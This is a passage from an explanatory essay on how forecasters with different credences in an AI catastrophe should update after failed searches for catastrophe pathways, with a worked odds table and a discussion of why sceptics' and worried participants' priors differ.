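Most participants would still have become more worried. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding. The median worried participant put that chance at 25%. If 2030 passed without one, their estimate of a catastrophe would fall from 25% to 22.8%. Waiting for a warning sign is therefore also a kind of search, and if no sign appears, the people who most expected one should be the most reassured.

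Of the study's questions expected to be settled by 2030, this one would narrow the gap between the two groups the most, but for a typical pair of participants, the expected gap would fall only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

### Two forecasters who accept the same ratio

Suppose one forecaster has a credence of 1% in an AI catastrophe and another has 30%. They search together for a plausible pathway, find none, and agree on a likelihood ratio of 0.7. Suppose also that neither forecaster's prior already allowed for this result, so updating on it doesn't count it twice. If the unused-pathway rate is 0.1, that ratio implies a detection rate of about a third, roughly what people working alone achieved in the Oklahoma experiments.

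| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 1% | 30% |
| Odds before | 0.0101 | 0.429 |
| Multiply by | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Odds after | 0.0071 | 0.300 |
| Credence after | 0.7% | 23% |

The gap has narrowed from 29 percentage points to about 22, but the second forecaster's odds are still 42 times the first's. Both have treated the evidence correctly, though an onlooker might accuse one of them of ignoring it. The second forecaster would fall below the first's starting point of 1% only after eleven independent failed searches of this quality, and searches by people with similar training are not independent.

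Two forecasters who agree on the quality of the search can still disagree on the ratio. Suppose both put the detection rate at 0.32 and the chance that a real pathway exists at 40%. The first must believe that people would almost certainly never follow it, which gives an unused-pathway rate of 0.39. The second, who is more worried, has a rate of 0.14. Their ratios are then 0.78 and 0.71, so the worried forecaster should lower their odds by the larger factor.

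To get much closer to agreement, the sceptics and the worried participants would have to discuss why their priors differ. In the 2023 study, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Looking for more pathways would not show which of these is the better starting point for judging advanced AI.
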